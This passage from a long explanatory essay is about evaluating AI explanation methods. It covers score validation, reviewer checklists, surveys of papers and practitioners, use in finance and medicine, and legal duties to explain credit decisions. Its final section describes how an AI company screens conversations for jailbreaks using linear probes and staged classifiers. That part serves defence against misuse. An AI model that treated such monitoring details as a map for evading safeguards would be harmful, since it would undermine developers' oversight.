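| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation for *n* methods is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6

A correlation of 0.6 could easily be chance. Five methods can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 21 of those would agree with the deletion ranking at least this well, so a worthless score would reach 0.6 or more 17.5% of the time. To get this below 5%, the bank would need a correlation of at least 0.9 with five methods or at least 0.6 with nine.

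The bank would need 576 participants to test nine methods with 64 people each, which is enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two methods. It could get more data points from the same experiment by comparing individual explanations, as Liedeker's and Nguyen's teams did. But a score that identifies the better explanations within each method might still rank the methods wrongly.

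The bank should also look at the results behind the ranks. On the question of whether an output would rise, the simulation correctly showed LIME to be by far the best explanation. Yet the table's rank correlation between simulated and human results is only 0.2, because the other three conditions came in a different order. That order hardly matters, since the human results for those three conditions did not differ significantly.

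A correlation that holds for one task may not hold for another. GradCAM was the most useful method for the huskies and wolves but not for the leaves, and diversity had opposite relationships with ratings for mushrooms and obesity. Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, suggest training a scoring program directly on people's judgments of explanations, but they caution that the program might pick up accidental patterns and fail on new data.

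A score can also stop predicting success on real tasks once researchers start to optimize it. Blurring a heat map improved its ROAR score without adding any information about the network, and methods designed to do well on deletion might improve their scores in similar ways. The bank should therefore include such methods when it repeats the test. Moshkovitz and colleagues expect even a validated score to reduce the number of experiments with people, not to replace them.

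## Checklists for proposing and reviewing a method

Reviewers can rarely repeat such experiments, so they have to judge a new method from what its authors report. Moshkovitz and colleagues turned their criticisms of the field into a five-point checklist:

| Point | Authors pass if they | Authors fail if they |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | State a precise objective that fits the intended use and users | Leave the goal undefined or circular |
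| Falsifiable claims | Make a claim that some experiment could refute | Treat the claim as self-evident |
| Faithfulness | Test whether the explanations match the model's behavior, with a test that suits the objective | Offer pictures that look right as proof |
| Application | Describe a concrete real-world use | Promise vaguely that the method "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | Test the method with its intended users in the intended setting | Report only synthetic scores |

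Authors who can't run a test with users can pass the last point with an automatic score validated for the same task. Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper passes all five points, but for each point they cite earlier work that passes it. They mainly criticize methods meant to help someone, not research aimed only at understanding how models work.

### Loan advice and autoencoder "concepts"

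Counterfactual explanations for refused loans do well on this checklist. Sparse autoencoder labels do much worse if authors present them as the model's "concepts":

| Point | Counterfactuals for refused loans | Autoencoder labels as "concepts" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Pass: the smallest feasible change that reverses the refusal | Fail: "concept" has no agreed meaning |
| Falsifiable claims | Pass: the model might still refuse the changed application | Pass only for narrower claims |
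| Faithfulness | Pass: the bank can run the model on the changed application | Partial: the usual test of a label ignores what the entry does |
| Application | Pass: helping an applicant to reapply | Partial: simpler methods often do the same job better |
| Evaluation in context | Not yet | Not yet |

The verdicts on definition are Moshkovitz and colleagues' own. The others rest largely on experiments by other teams.

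The faithfulness test for a counterfactual takes one run of the model and checks the advice, but not the reason for the refusal. The advice can go out of date if the bank retrains the model before the applicant returns. Evaluation in context is the weak point, because participants in the studies by Liedeker's and Tominaga's teams rated counterfactuals or imagined a refusal. A bank could test the advice better by giving it to a random half of its refused applicants and comparing how many in each half later got a loan.

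For the autoencoder, no experiment can show that an entry labeled "missed payments" is not a concept until someone defines "concept". Experiments can refute narrower claims. One is that the label predicts when the entry is active, though the experiments by Heap's team and Chanin showed that confirming this proves little. A stronger claim is that turning the entry up or down changes the refusals.

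Authors could do better on the checklist by changing their claim to, for example, "Developers who see a list of autoencoder entries find more errors in a loan dataset than developers who see the results of a linear probe." This claim specifies the user, the use and the result that would refute it, and it doesn't depend on what a concept is.

### What published papers report

The survey of 617 papers shows how often authors claim to meet some of these points. Moshkovitz and colleagues also put the same questions to papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and ACL, a conference on language processing:

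| Share of papers that claim to | Three machine learning conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Give a formal definition | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Show a concrete benefit | 76% | 85% | 86% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, not whether the claims were right. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for rare features. If the model wrongly answered yes for 5% of the papers without a user study, and missed no paper that had one, the true share of papers with a user study would be about 6% instead of the measured 11%.

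A paper could be among the 76% without describing a use for anyone but the researchers, because the question about benefits counted experiments in which researchers improved a model's performance. Some papers without a faithfulness test may not have needed one, because about half of the papers claimed to study inherently interpretable models. If the model itself is the explanation, authors don't need to test whether the two agree.

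Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a far lower share of human studies. They identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract, and 128 of these (0.7% of all the papers) reported a study with people.

This share is best read as a minimum. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before one of several words, including "experiment", "test" and "interview" but not "study", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%.

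An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), found a higher rate of user testing. It examined more than 300 papers that introduced a method at major AI conferences. One in five tested the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked convincing. The three reviews cover different sets of papers, but in each of them, a fifth or less of the papers included user studies.

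Even a study with people may fail the fifth point. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used college students in place of the intended experts, and some had only two or three experts. In many, researchers only asked whether the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

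### Instruments for other users

The five points suit someone reviewing a paper, but people choosing a method or using one in a hospital need other information. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) provides a form for describing a method to its potential users, and *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for clinical tools. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets standards for using interpretability to evaluate models. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) introduces a grading system called TRUST. Barez and colleagues have a protocol for research on model internals.

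| Instrument | Main users | Purpose | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point checklist | Authors and reviewers | Judging a paper | 5 points |
| Fact sheet | People who build or choose methods | Comparing methods and software | 36 properties |
| Nauta's list | Researchers planning tests | Choosing automatic scores | 12 properties, such as correctness and compactness |
| Barez's protocol | Researchers studying model internals | Reporting bad results along with good ones | 5 dimensions |
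| Lee's standards | Researchers evaluating models | Judging types of method | 3 standards |
| TRUST card | Scientists and organizations that deploy AI | Grading the evidence for a method | 5 tiers |
| CLIX-M | Clinicians, developers and journal reviewers | Evaluating explanations in clinical tools | 14 items |

The fact sheets cover risks that the five points leave out. Explanations can reveal a model to people who want to copy or game it. In the earlier loan example, the applicant could close a gap of 30 points by earning £15,000 more or owing £6,000 less. Anyone who sees both counterfactuals can work out that a pound of debt counts 2.5 times as much as a pound of income. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer advice, such as "slightly more", but this would also be harder to follow and test. They want each sheet to specify whether it describes a method in theory or a particular program, because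 software can lose properties that the theory guarantees. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar card that combines a description of the method with measured scores.

Barez and colleagues use the simpler of the two circuit scores given earlier, *m*(*C*)/*m*(*N*), and call it sufficiency. They add formulas for two other questions that a reviewer might ask about a circuit. If *m*(*N*) measures a behavior of the full model and *S* is the set of parts said to cause it, then

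necessity = 1 − *m*(*S* overwritten) / *m*(*N*)

specificity = |effect of overwriting *S* on this behavior| / Σ |effect on each behavior tested|

Suppose a loan model's preference for refusal falls from 4 to 1 when researchers overwrite a few attention heads, and two unrelated behaviors shift by 0.5 and 0.25. Necessity is the fraction of the preference removed, 3/4 = 0.75. Specificity is the preference's share of the total change, 3/3.75 = 0.8. If the researchers had tested no other behavior, specificity would have been a perfect 1, so reviewers should check the choice of control behaviors as well as the score.

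The protocol also requires comparisons with simple baselines, runs with several random seeds, and a report of cases where the method failed. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies and that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary.

Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rated four types of method, including concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts that experts chose in advance:

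| Type of method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention weights | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

To show why a reproducible claim may not be enough, they describe a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose one neuron controls this choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. "The neuron detects doctors" and "the neuron detects men" will then fit equally well, however often researchers repeat the analysis. Only the first suggests that the model is biased. A sentence about a female doctor could separate the two readings, because their predictions for it differ.

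Ratings of whole types of method are too coarse for a reviewer, though, because the same method can support both an untestable claim and one that is easy to test, as the autoencoder example showed.

TRUST has the most demanding top grade, which requires a method to suggest something new that a later experiment confirms. Sanchez and Yu give this grade to iterative random forests, which look for features that matter in combination. In a study of an inherited heart disease, biologists reviewed the method's gene combinations alongside random ones without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments then confirmed four of the method's five suggestions.

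Few explanations have passed a test this strict. But another part of the evidence for the top grade is weaker, because it consists of 20 interactions in fruit flies, 80% of which already had published experimental support. Yu also helped develop all four methods the paper grades, and the framework grew out of work on the one with the best grades, so independent graders might give lower grades.

CLIX-M is closest to daily use. Clinicians rate explanations on four-point scales for relevance, coherence and actionability. For example, a long hospital stay may predict that a patient will get worse, but it rates poorly on actionability because clinicians can't change it. Brankovic and colleagues warn that counterfactuals may take too long to use in intensive care.

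A drawback of the coherence scale is that explanations score higher when they match what clinicians already believe. Clinicians would have rated the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data as incoherent, even though they needed to know about it. The correctness item has a similar problem, since one of its suggested measures for medical images is whether an explanation highlights the regions that experts consider relevant. If a model relies on the wrong region, an explanation that accurately shows this would score badly. Hospitals that use CLIX-M should therefore treat a low rating as a reason to examine the model as well as the explanation, and test faithfulness separately.

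### Evidence that checklists change practice

The best evidence for checklists comes from outside interpretability. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites a review that found that CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials, made reports more complete. It also cites evidence that a checklist for surgical teams reduced deaths and complications. The surgical result is less relevant here because surgical teams act on their checklist during an operation, while researchers fill in a reporting checklist after most of the work is done.

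*Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) compared NLP papers from before and after conferences introduced a reproducibility checklist. Reporting rose on 8 of 10 items, and most reviewers who gave feedback found the checklist at least somewhat useful. But the earlier figures came from a manual check of 50 papers and the later ones from authors' own answers, so some of the rise may reflect authors overrating their own reporting. Reporting also seemed to level off after the initial improvement.

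More reporting doesn't guarantee better research. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the checklist at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone with fabricated results could fill it in as easily as anyone else.

It is also hard to measure whether authors take a checklist seriously. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) judged authors' justifications for answering "no" by their length, though a ten-word justification can be adequate. It did not check whether the sections authors cited for a "yes" addressed the question.

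There seems to be no comparable before-and-after study of interpretability checklists, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues examined closely, 11 cited a 2017 survey that had criticized the lack of empirical testing. Six of those 11 ran a study with people, about the same proportion as among the rest. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' data, between 9% and 11% of the papers at each of the six conferences had user studies. The last conference took place more than five years after the fact sheets appeared.

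Some researchers do use these checklists. *EXCODER* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series such as sensor readings, took its tests from Nauta's twelve properties. It tested completeness with deletion tests, continuity with small changes to the input, and coherence by measuring whether different explanation methods agreed. The list led to broader testing than a few chosen examples would have, but agreement between methods is a doubtful sign of quality when the methods measure different things.

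A study of blood sugar prediction in people with diabetes, *Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, shows how a checklist can make a weak inference seem well supported. Clinicians reviewed the model's decision paths, and the researchers compared its thresholds with the medical literature. They concluded that the patterns reflected real mechanisms, not coincidental correlations, and that this satisfied CLIX-M's requirement for plausibility. But experts can find a correlation plausible whether or not it is causal, and CLIX-M itself includes a warning that popular methods such as SHAP and LIME do not establish causes.

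Brankovic and colleagues call their checklist, CLIX-M, provisional and plan further rounds of expert consultation and field tests. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* notes that CLIX-M needs validation in clinics before anyone adopts it as a reporting standard.

### Whether definitions should come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize clear goals and tests over new methods, though they do not propose stopping work on methods. One objection is that the field is too young for this. If many current methods are broken, a theory built around them could preserve their mistakes, and it might be quicker to discard them and try something else. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want goals and tests that future methods would also have to meet, not theorems about existing methods.

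A second objection is that informal methods can help people now, and most of the practitioners surveyed in the same paper said these methods had helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that neglecting foundations does more harm in the long run, because researchers waste effort on dead ends. The history of sparse autoencoders gives this some support, since researchers might have learned sooner how they compare with linear probes if they had agreed on a test at the start.

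A harder objection to answer is that deep learning engineers found designs that worked long before anyone could explain why, and interpretability might develop in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is unlikely because interpretability researchers have nothing like the shared benchmarks that showed deep learning researchers whether a change had improved accuracy.

This is a good reply, but it is a better argument for measurement than for formal definitions. Researchers improved image classifiers without defining "cat", because labeled photographs were enough to show which classifier was better. Auditing games can serve a similar purpose in interpretability, since researchers can count how often investigators succeed without defining "concept". Researchers with a test like this can reasonably leave some definitions for later, as long as the test resembles the task they care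 about. Without such a test, they need a precise objective before they can tell whether a new method is an improvement.

Critics also worry that authors will just tick the boxes. Sokol and Flach avoided calling their form a standard, partly because they feared that enforcement would slow research, and they let users fill in as much or as little as they want. This keeps the burden low but lets authors skip awkward questions. Moshkovitz and colleagues would rather change the incentives by having reviewers accept a well-formulated problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

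Conferences could also require results instead of yes-or-no answers. Almost any author can write "yes, see section 4" next to "faithfulness", but a reviewer with access to the model can check a short result such as "We ran the model on 500 changed applications and it approved 488".

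## Why practitioners adopt explanation techniques or do without them

Practitioners can adopt an explanation method without any such review. To find out how they choose, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people with experience of interpretability. Nine had used only inherently interpretable models in the project they described. The other 34 had used post-hoc methods, and of these, 24 worked at universities and six in industry.

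### How users choose and check their methods

The 34 users of post-hoc methods could give several answers to each question:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of method | Feature attribution | 70.6% |
| | Concept-based explanations | 29.4% |
| Reason for choosing it | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
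| Goal | Understanding patterns in data | 58.8% |
| | Increasing trust | 58.8% |
| | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Check on correctness | Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | User study | 11.8% |
| | None | 23.5% |
| Difficulty | Not knowing how to check quality | 44.1% |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% |
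| | Fitting the method into existing work | 38.2% |
| Outcome | Helped moderately or significantly | 76.5% |

Convenience and popularity mattered more than evidence when practitioners chose explanation techniques. The most common way of checking explanations was weak because it tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model. Of the eight practitioners who did no check, five assumed their explanations were correct because the explanations matched what they expected.

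Most respondents still said the methods had helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of selection bias, because people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The questions also concerned a project that had used such a method, so the results provide little evidence about people who considered one and decided against it.

Users can also be wrong about how much a tool has helped them. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that the data scientists they studied over-trusted and misused two popular interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Someone who misreads a SHAP chart may sincerely report that it was useful.

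In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, most of them from industry, who worked on explaining models that process text. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. Only four considered the methods they used sufficient for their goals.

This is consistent with the survey, since a method can help moderately and still not be sufficient, and text is a hard case for these tools. The interviewees said large language models were too big for their usual methods, and explanations could take too long to compute for a system that has to respond quickly. Others struggled with unmaintained software, a lack of benchmarks, or poor explanations for languages other than English. Some lacked knowledge of the subject. For example, an engineer who explains a model of medical texts may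 not know whether the highlighted terms make sense.

The samples of 34 and 15 are too small to establish how common any of these problems is, but both studies found that people had trouble judging the quality of an explanation and communicating it to others.

### What has changed since 2020

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at about 30 organizations for a study published in 2020. They found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging the models, not the people affected by the models' decisions.

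The intended audience now seems broader. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 21 of the 34 respondents made explanations for machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts. These counts show only whom the explanations were meant for, and 15 of the 34 respondents had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The two studies sampled different groups, so comparing them can't establish a trend.

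Explanation tools have changed less than the models they explain. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) were still the most common methods among the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed. Eight of the 34 survey respondents had used a newer type of explanation, based on language models. Only four had used mechanistic interpretability, which the developers of frontier models apply to their own systems.

### Finance: regulators ask, colleagues have to understand

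Financial firms use explanation methods widely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms used AI. Of those, 81% used some explanation method, and more than half used at least three. The most popular were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%).

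Among firms that used or planned to use AI, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they had, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. A bank can calculate SHAP scores for such a model if the seller lets it run altered applications through the model, but the bank can't tell from the scores what data the seller used for training or left out.

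Firms still depend heavily on outside suppliers. The next edition of the survey, published in October 2026, found that 86% of firms used AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. The answers were self-reported, and about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire. The 24% is not comparable with the earlier 34%, because the earlier question also covered models built in-house.

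For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings. The interviewees generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that any system must meet. A consultant who certifies AI systems said a bank "would just not get the approval" without explainability. Another interviewee said explanations were mostly for the regulator.

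UK supervisors and banks' chief risk officers have met to discuss explainability and other parts of managing model risk, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that a group set up with the Financial Conduct Authority had almost finished a workshop on explainability in generative AI by June. Lack of explainability was also among the top-ranked risks in a global survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*.

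An explanation made for a regulator may be no use to a bank's own staff. A developer interviewed by Evite and colleagues had built a credit model for a bank in Asia, with unusual inputs such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. The business team didn't understand the developer's SHAP charts because it was used to regression coefficients. The developer had to group the charts by hand according to whether an input raised the score steadily, lowered it, or had a more complicated effect.

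Some banks now have language models turn SHAP scores into sentences, a step that can introduce errors. One interviewee who did this found the results easier to understand, but another warned that such text may have little to do with the input and stressed the need for constant manual checks. Fluent text could misstate a SHAP score that was already open to several interpretations.

Speed and cost also limit what firms can use. In general, calculating exact Shapley values for a model with 20 inputs requires its output for every combination of present and absent inputs, which is

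2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576

combinations for a single decision. Approximations and special methods for decision trees avoid most of this work, but a fraud check that has to finish while the customer waits may still have no time for an explanation. One interviewee said that searching for counterfactuals is very expensive for a large model. Another thought that nobody would use a tool that took an hour to answer. People who were still developing a system cared much less about speed, and one was happy to start a calculation in the evening and collect the results the next morning.

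The interviews explain why a firm might calculate explanations but rarely act on them. If the main purpose is to satisfy an examiner, the firm has met its goal once the explanation is on file, and it doesn't need to find out whether loan officers or fraud analysts make better decisions with it. The experiments with fraud analysts suggest that explanations often wouldn't improve these decisions.

### Medicine: what clinicians prefer

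Developers of medical systems often add explanations to gain users' acceptance. One data scientist told Dhaini and colleagues that doctors and patients can be afraid to trust a model whose output isn't explained, and that explanations remove this obstacle. Another had worked on a medical project that required explanations from the start because users wanted to see which features the model relied on.

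Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 US clinicians to compare four kinds of explanation. More than three quarters were nurses, and fewer than one in ten were doctors. The model read notes written when patients entered intensive care and predicted whether they would die in the hospital. Each clinician saw one example of each method:

| Explanation | Where it comes from | Clinicians who liked it best |
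|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | GPT-4 reads the note and lists reasons for and against the predicted outcome | 15 |
| LIME | The model's responses to notes with words removed or changed | 12 |
| Similar patients | The three most similar past cases with the same outcome | Few |
| Attention highlights | Attention weights inside the model | 0 |

The clinicians liked GPT-4's explanation best, but it was one of the least likely to reveal why the model made its prediction. GPT-4 never had access to the model's calculations and instead gave medical reasons why a patient like this might die or survive. Those reasons may be useful to a nurse, but they would look just as sensible if the model had relied on something absurd.

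Attention highlights came directly from the model. Twenty-one clinicians complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome, and some objected to words like "of" and "with". Attention weights may be a poor explanation, or the model may have used the notes in a strange way. The clinicians' ratings can't distinguish these possibilities. Fourteen clinicians liked LIME's highlights because the words matched their own thinking, which is also a judgment of plausibility.

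The prediction model was not very accurate. It classified 87.9% of test patients correctly, whereas predicting survival for everyone would have been right for

8,797 / (8,797 + 1,025) = 89.6%

of them. The model did identify some of the patients who died, which the constant prediction never would, so it was not useless. But Hou and Wang asked whether explanations seemed reasonable and useful, not whether they helped clinicians notice wrong predictions. They also removed examples with obvious errors before the survey. The clinicians' answers are therefore evidence about which explanations might get a tool onto a ward, not about whether the tool should be there.

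Increased trust was the hardest to achieve of the benefits Hou and Wang asked about. Written reasons and similar patients did best at increasing it. The result for similar patients is a little surprising, since clinicians ranked that method last for actual use. Some clinicians wanted evidence they could inspect, but those in intensive care may not have time to read three more patients' notes.

How much people say they want explanations also depends on how researchers ask. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (Alamoudi and Solaiman, 2026) surveyed 60 people about a proposed tool that would sort online reviews of doctors and hospitals. When asked whether explanations would increase their trust, 82% chose one of the top two answers. When asked in an open-ended question what would make them adopt the tool, only eight (13%) mentioned explanations or transparency, while 18 mentioned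 ease of use. When asked what would put them off, 18 named inaccuracy and four named a lack of clear explanations.

The participants were unusually familiar with AI, and choosing a doctor from reviews is very different from diagnosis. Still, the gap between 82% and 13% is a reason to distrust surveys that ask only whether people would like an explanation, because few people will decline one when they give up nothing to get it.

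### Legal duties to explain

Few users in these studies wanted explanations for legal compliance, although companies often present them as a legal necessity. Three of the 34 respondents in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues named compliance as a goal, and it was among the motivations of one of the 15 interviewees in Dhaini's study. Three out of 34 is compatible with a true share of about 2% to 24%, and university researchers seldom have to answer to a regulator. The interviews in finance, where firms do answer to regulators, give a very different impression.

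Three laws are particularly relevant to a refused loan:

| Law | Who is entitled to an explanation | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | A person subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| AI Act, EU | A person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements |
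| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US | An applicant whom a lender turns down | The specific main reasons |

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

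The court added that it could be enough to tell people to what extent the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter's team had proposed with the GDPR in mind. A lender that has calculated only SHAP scores would not have this information.

The AI Act's right to an explanation covers credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from those duties, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so it is unlikely to have influenced many lenders yet.

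US law instead requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it considered, but the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, according to the official commentary on the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A reason such as "length of employment" can be enough. Feature attribution seems well suited to finding such reasons, since a lender can report the inputs with the most negative scores. But SHAP can assign a score to an input that the model's formula never used for that applicant, as it did with the salaried applicant's years in business. If such an input had the most negative score, the notice would give a false reason.

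None of these laws specifies SHAP, LIME or any other technique. The industry practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed found it hard to work out what regulations such as the AI Act required of them and wanted precise specifications. A company unsure of its duties may choose a popular method because it is easier to defend.

Regulators can also influence which models a bank builds. Two of the people Evite and colleagues interviewed said that European banking authorities do not allow neural networks or complex boosting methods for decisions. Their account doesn't describe practice everywhere. In the 2024 UK survey, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was the most common type of model and made up 32% of all uses of AI, though not all of those uses were decisions about customers.

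Where rules are looser, banks have more freedom to use opaque models. One interviewee in a less strict market said that regulators there did not really ask how the model worked. The developer of the Asian credit model used unconventional data and reported that the bank's credit card business grew by 40%. This developer still had to explain the model, because colleagues would not use something they did not understand. Even without legal requirements, developers would need explanations to persuade colleagues and customers.

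### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin answers most of these difficulties by calling for readable models in high-stakes decisions. She explained how she came to this view in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Early in her career, she used machine learning to predict which parts of New York's power grid needed repair. The data included trouble tickets that were hard to understand and cable records going back to the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power company's engineers could see what was wrong with both the models and the data, and they helped fix them. Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes.

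The story is good evidence that experts can improve a model they can read. It is weaker evidence that simple models are inherently more accurate, because the black boxes might also have improved with the corrected data.

Rudin's more general argument concerns noise. Loan defaults, crimes and illnesses depend partly on events that no model can foresee. Suppose a complex model correctly identifies 90% of borrowers who would normally repay or default, and a simple model identifies 86%. Then chance events, such as losing a job or inheriting money, reverse the outcome for a share *q* of borrowers at random. A model with an accuracy of *a* before these events will have a measured accuracy of

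*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*q* = *q* + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

If *q* is 0.3, the complex model scores 66.0% and the simple one 64.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6. In practice it may shrink further, because a complex model trained on noisy data is more likely to learn accidental patterns. Rudin says she and her collaborators have proved that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy.

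She connects this to the Rashomon effect, named after a Japanese film, which is that many quite different models can fit the same data about equally well. The set of good models is

*R*(ε) = {*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f**) + ε}

where *L* is a model's error, *f** is the best model and ε is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. If a bank accepts 2 points, the simple model in the example is outside the set without noise and inside it with noise. A larger set is more likely to contain a model that is readable, or one that also satisfies a fairness requirement.

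The Rashomon effect also limits what an explanation can establish, because an input may be important in one good model and irrelevant in another. Rudin therefore recommends looking at the whole set of good models to find out which inputs matter in all of them, in some or in none. A lender using a readable model can show an applicant exactly why it refused a loan, but an equally accurate model might have led the lender to approve it.

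Her argument is strongest for data in tables, such as credit records, and the pneumonia study supports it. It doesn't extend easily to language models, which have no readable equivalent. People who worked with text told Dhaini and colleagues in interviews that readable models often performed worse. In the 2024 UK survey, large general-purpose models of this type already accounted for 17% of firms' AI uses. A bank that buys a credit model from a supplier may also be unable to replace it with a readable one.

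The nine survey respondents who used only readable models give some idea of which problems switching to such models would solve. All nine said their approach had helped, and seven said it had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who used post-hoc methods. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. Rudin is also one of the survey's authors. Three of the nine still had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and three had trouble fitting the method into their work. These shares are not much lower than those among the other respondents.

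The experiments with apartment prices showed that making a model readable doesn't guarantee that people will catch its mistakes either. But it lets them inspect the rule itself before anyone uses it, instead of inferring the rule from one explained decision at a time. With little effort, a bank can train a readable model on the same loan data and compare its errors on new applications with those of the opaque model. It can then add SHAP to the opaque model only if the readable one makes enough extra errors to matter.

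## How AI companies use interpretability on their own models

The developers of the largest language models have no readable model they could use instead, but they have full access to their models' activations, which a bank that buys a model from a supplier usually lacks. They use this access to screen conversations for misuse, test models before release and investigate misbehavior.

### Probes that screen conversations

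AI companies check huge numbers of conversations for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A second language model can read each conversation, but this takes a lot of computation. A linear probe reuses activations that the main model has already computed, so it adds only a weighted sum for each token. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. It cautioned that the probes still needed testing against attackers who adapt to them.

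Anthropic later combined probes with other classifiers in the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Its previous defense had added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. A newer classifier, which reads the request and the answer together, cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in tests with human attackers but increased compute by 50%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The company therefore split the system into two stages, the first of which uses much less compute. The first stage screens everything and passes only what looks suspicious to the second, so a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block a harmless request.

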